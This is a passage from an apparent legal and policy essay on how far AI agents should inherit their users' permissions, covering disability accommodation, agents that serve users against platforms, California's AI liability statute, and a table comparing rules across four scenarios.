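A conduct test seems fairer for a single errand. The Ninth Circuit applied one in Perplexity's case when it asked who had entered Amazon's computers.

### People who need the device

Disabled people have good reason to object to several of these rules, which treat an unaided person as the normal case. In Kerr's Year Zero, a blind person cannot look out of the window. A deaf employee may need captions to follow a meeting, and someone who can't use a mouse may need an agent to buy the boots. A rule that permitted only what people can do without equipment would give the least freedom to those who rely on equipment most.

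The baseline could instead be what an ordinary participant may see, hear or do, by whatever means a person needs to do the same. Live captions that disappear after the meeting give a deaf employee roughly what everyone else in the room has. A colleague with a memory impairment may need a lasting transcript, which conflicts with the other speakers' interest in having their words forgotten. Letting that colleague keep a transcript, but limiting who else may read it, seems better than banning transcripts or letting everyone keep one. American employers already have to make reasonable accommodations of this kind.

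People may have to reveal a disability to claim an exception, which is a reason to prefer a general permission where the outsider has little at stake. A shop, for example, doesn't need to know why a customer would rather have an agent click the buttons.

### People who face large companies

The other objection is that limiting individuals to what they can see and remember themselves would widen the power gap between them and large companies, which already combine what they know about millions of customers. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want people to have agents that serve only the user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Such agents could detect online tracking, read a platform's content without its advertisements and make it easier to switch to a competitor.

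Researchers have shown that companies can hide things from customers that one person with a browser would struggle to discover. EFF describes a ProPublica investigation that used a program to imitate an Amazon shopper without a Prime subscription and found that the site's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. The ACLU recalls a Meta report that named an obscure website linked to former football players as the most viewed page on Facebook. *The New York Times* found that an earlier version of the report had instead named a news story about a death allegedly linked to the COVID-19 vaccine.

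This is a convincing argument for letting agents examine companies, but a poor one for letting them examine neighbours. A neighbour doesn't keep a database on the user and may be the weaker party, particularly if only the user can afford a good agent.

The aim of balancing the platforms' power doesn't justify letting every agent inherit its user's permissions. Kapoor and colleagues expect most early agents to belong to the platforms, which could use what the agents learn to influence users and favour their own products. If these agents could see everything their users may see, inheritance would strengthen the companies it was supposed to balance.

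### Paying for what the agent does

One way to justify a broad permission is to make whoever benefits from it pay for the harm. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, moves in this direction by barring both providers and users from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. Its definition of AI includes systems with varying levels of autonomy. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, on cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

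The statute stops defendants from excusing themselves by blaming the AI, but they can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else was partly at fault. The person suing still needs a recognized legal claim. If watching a street for a month violates nobody's legal rights, the statute doesn't give the neighbours a claim. It probably doesn't solve the stolen-password problem either, because a user who says "I never intended to enter that account" is denying the intent that a CFAA claim requires rather than blaming the AI.

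Responsibility works best when somebody notices the loss. A customer will see an unwanted pair of boots on the bill, but someone whose routine is recorded in a stranger's log may never learn of it, and might struggle to put a monetary value on the harm. Criminal enforcement could help in serious cases. According to Baker McKenzie, a presidential order of June 2026 directed the Justice Department to prioritize AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access data unlawfully. Companies can also keep detailed logs to establish later what an agent did, although a log of everything an agent saw is itself a collection of other people's information.

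### The four assignments under each rule

The rules give the same answer for the easiest versions of the assignments, such as glancing at the street or reading one deed. The table covers harder versions. In one, the agent watches the street for a month and keeps a searchable log. In another, the provider's servers transcribe a meeting in New York, and only the user has agreed to the transcript. In a third, the shop has told the provider to keep its agents out. In the last, the user wants everything about the neighbour, including the posts on the health forum. In every case, the provider uses none of the information for its own purposes.

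| Rule | Street | Meeting | Boots | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wu's presumption, extended beyond websites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate permission | No, because nobody can ask every passer-by | Only if the others agree | No | Depends on whether the websites or the neighbour must agree |
| Equilibrium-adjustment | Watching, but not the log | Notes, but probably not a permanent transcript | Yes | Single records, but not the whole file |
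| Contextual integrity | Probably not the log | Depends on the kind of meeting | Probably | The deed, but not the illness |
| A human's duties | Yes, unless it amounts to stalking | Yes | Probably not, once the shop has refused | Yes, unless it amounts to harassment |

Full inheritance and Wu's presumption lead to the same results only because this provider keeps nothing for itself. If the provider trained its models on the footage, the transcript and the file, Wu's presumption could fail for that use in every column.

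The disagreement about the boots is over how much the shop's refusal matters. If the shop turned away a human assistant, the assistant could not normally insist on coming back, so an agent with a human's duties would have to stay out too. The refusal matters less under equilibrium-adjustment and contextual integrity, because buying one pair of boots takes nothing from the shop that it didn't already offer its customers. Under equilibrium-adjustment, however, a million agents checking the price every minute could justify a limit on how often each one checks.

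In the street and neighbour cases, the rules differ on whether an accumulated record needs its own justification. Full inheritance and the human comparison allow the record because each step was lawful for a person. Equilibrium-adjustment and contextual integrity usually reject it, but for different reasons, so their results can differ. Suppose the neighbour had used a pseudonym that any acquaintance would recognize. Under contextual integrity, exposing the illness would still be an inappropriate flow, but equilibrium-adjustment would give little reason to reject it, because the agent had saved its user hardly any effort.

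Some of these rules can be combined. Wu's presumption can determine whether an agent counts as its user when it enters a website, and an adjusted rule can determine what the agent may keep and combine afterwards. The agent could then buy the boots and take notes at the meeting, but its user would need a good reason, beyond curiosity, to keep a month of recordings of the street or a full file on the neighbour. František Ryneš would have had such a reason, because people had repeatedly attacked his home.
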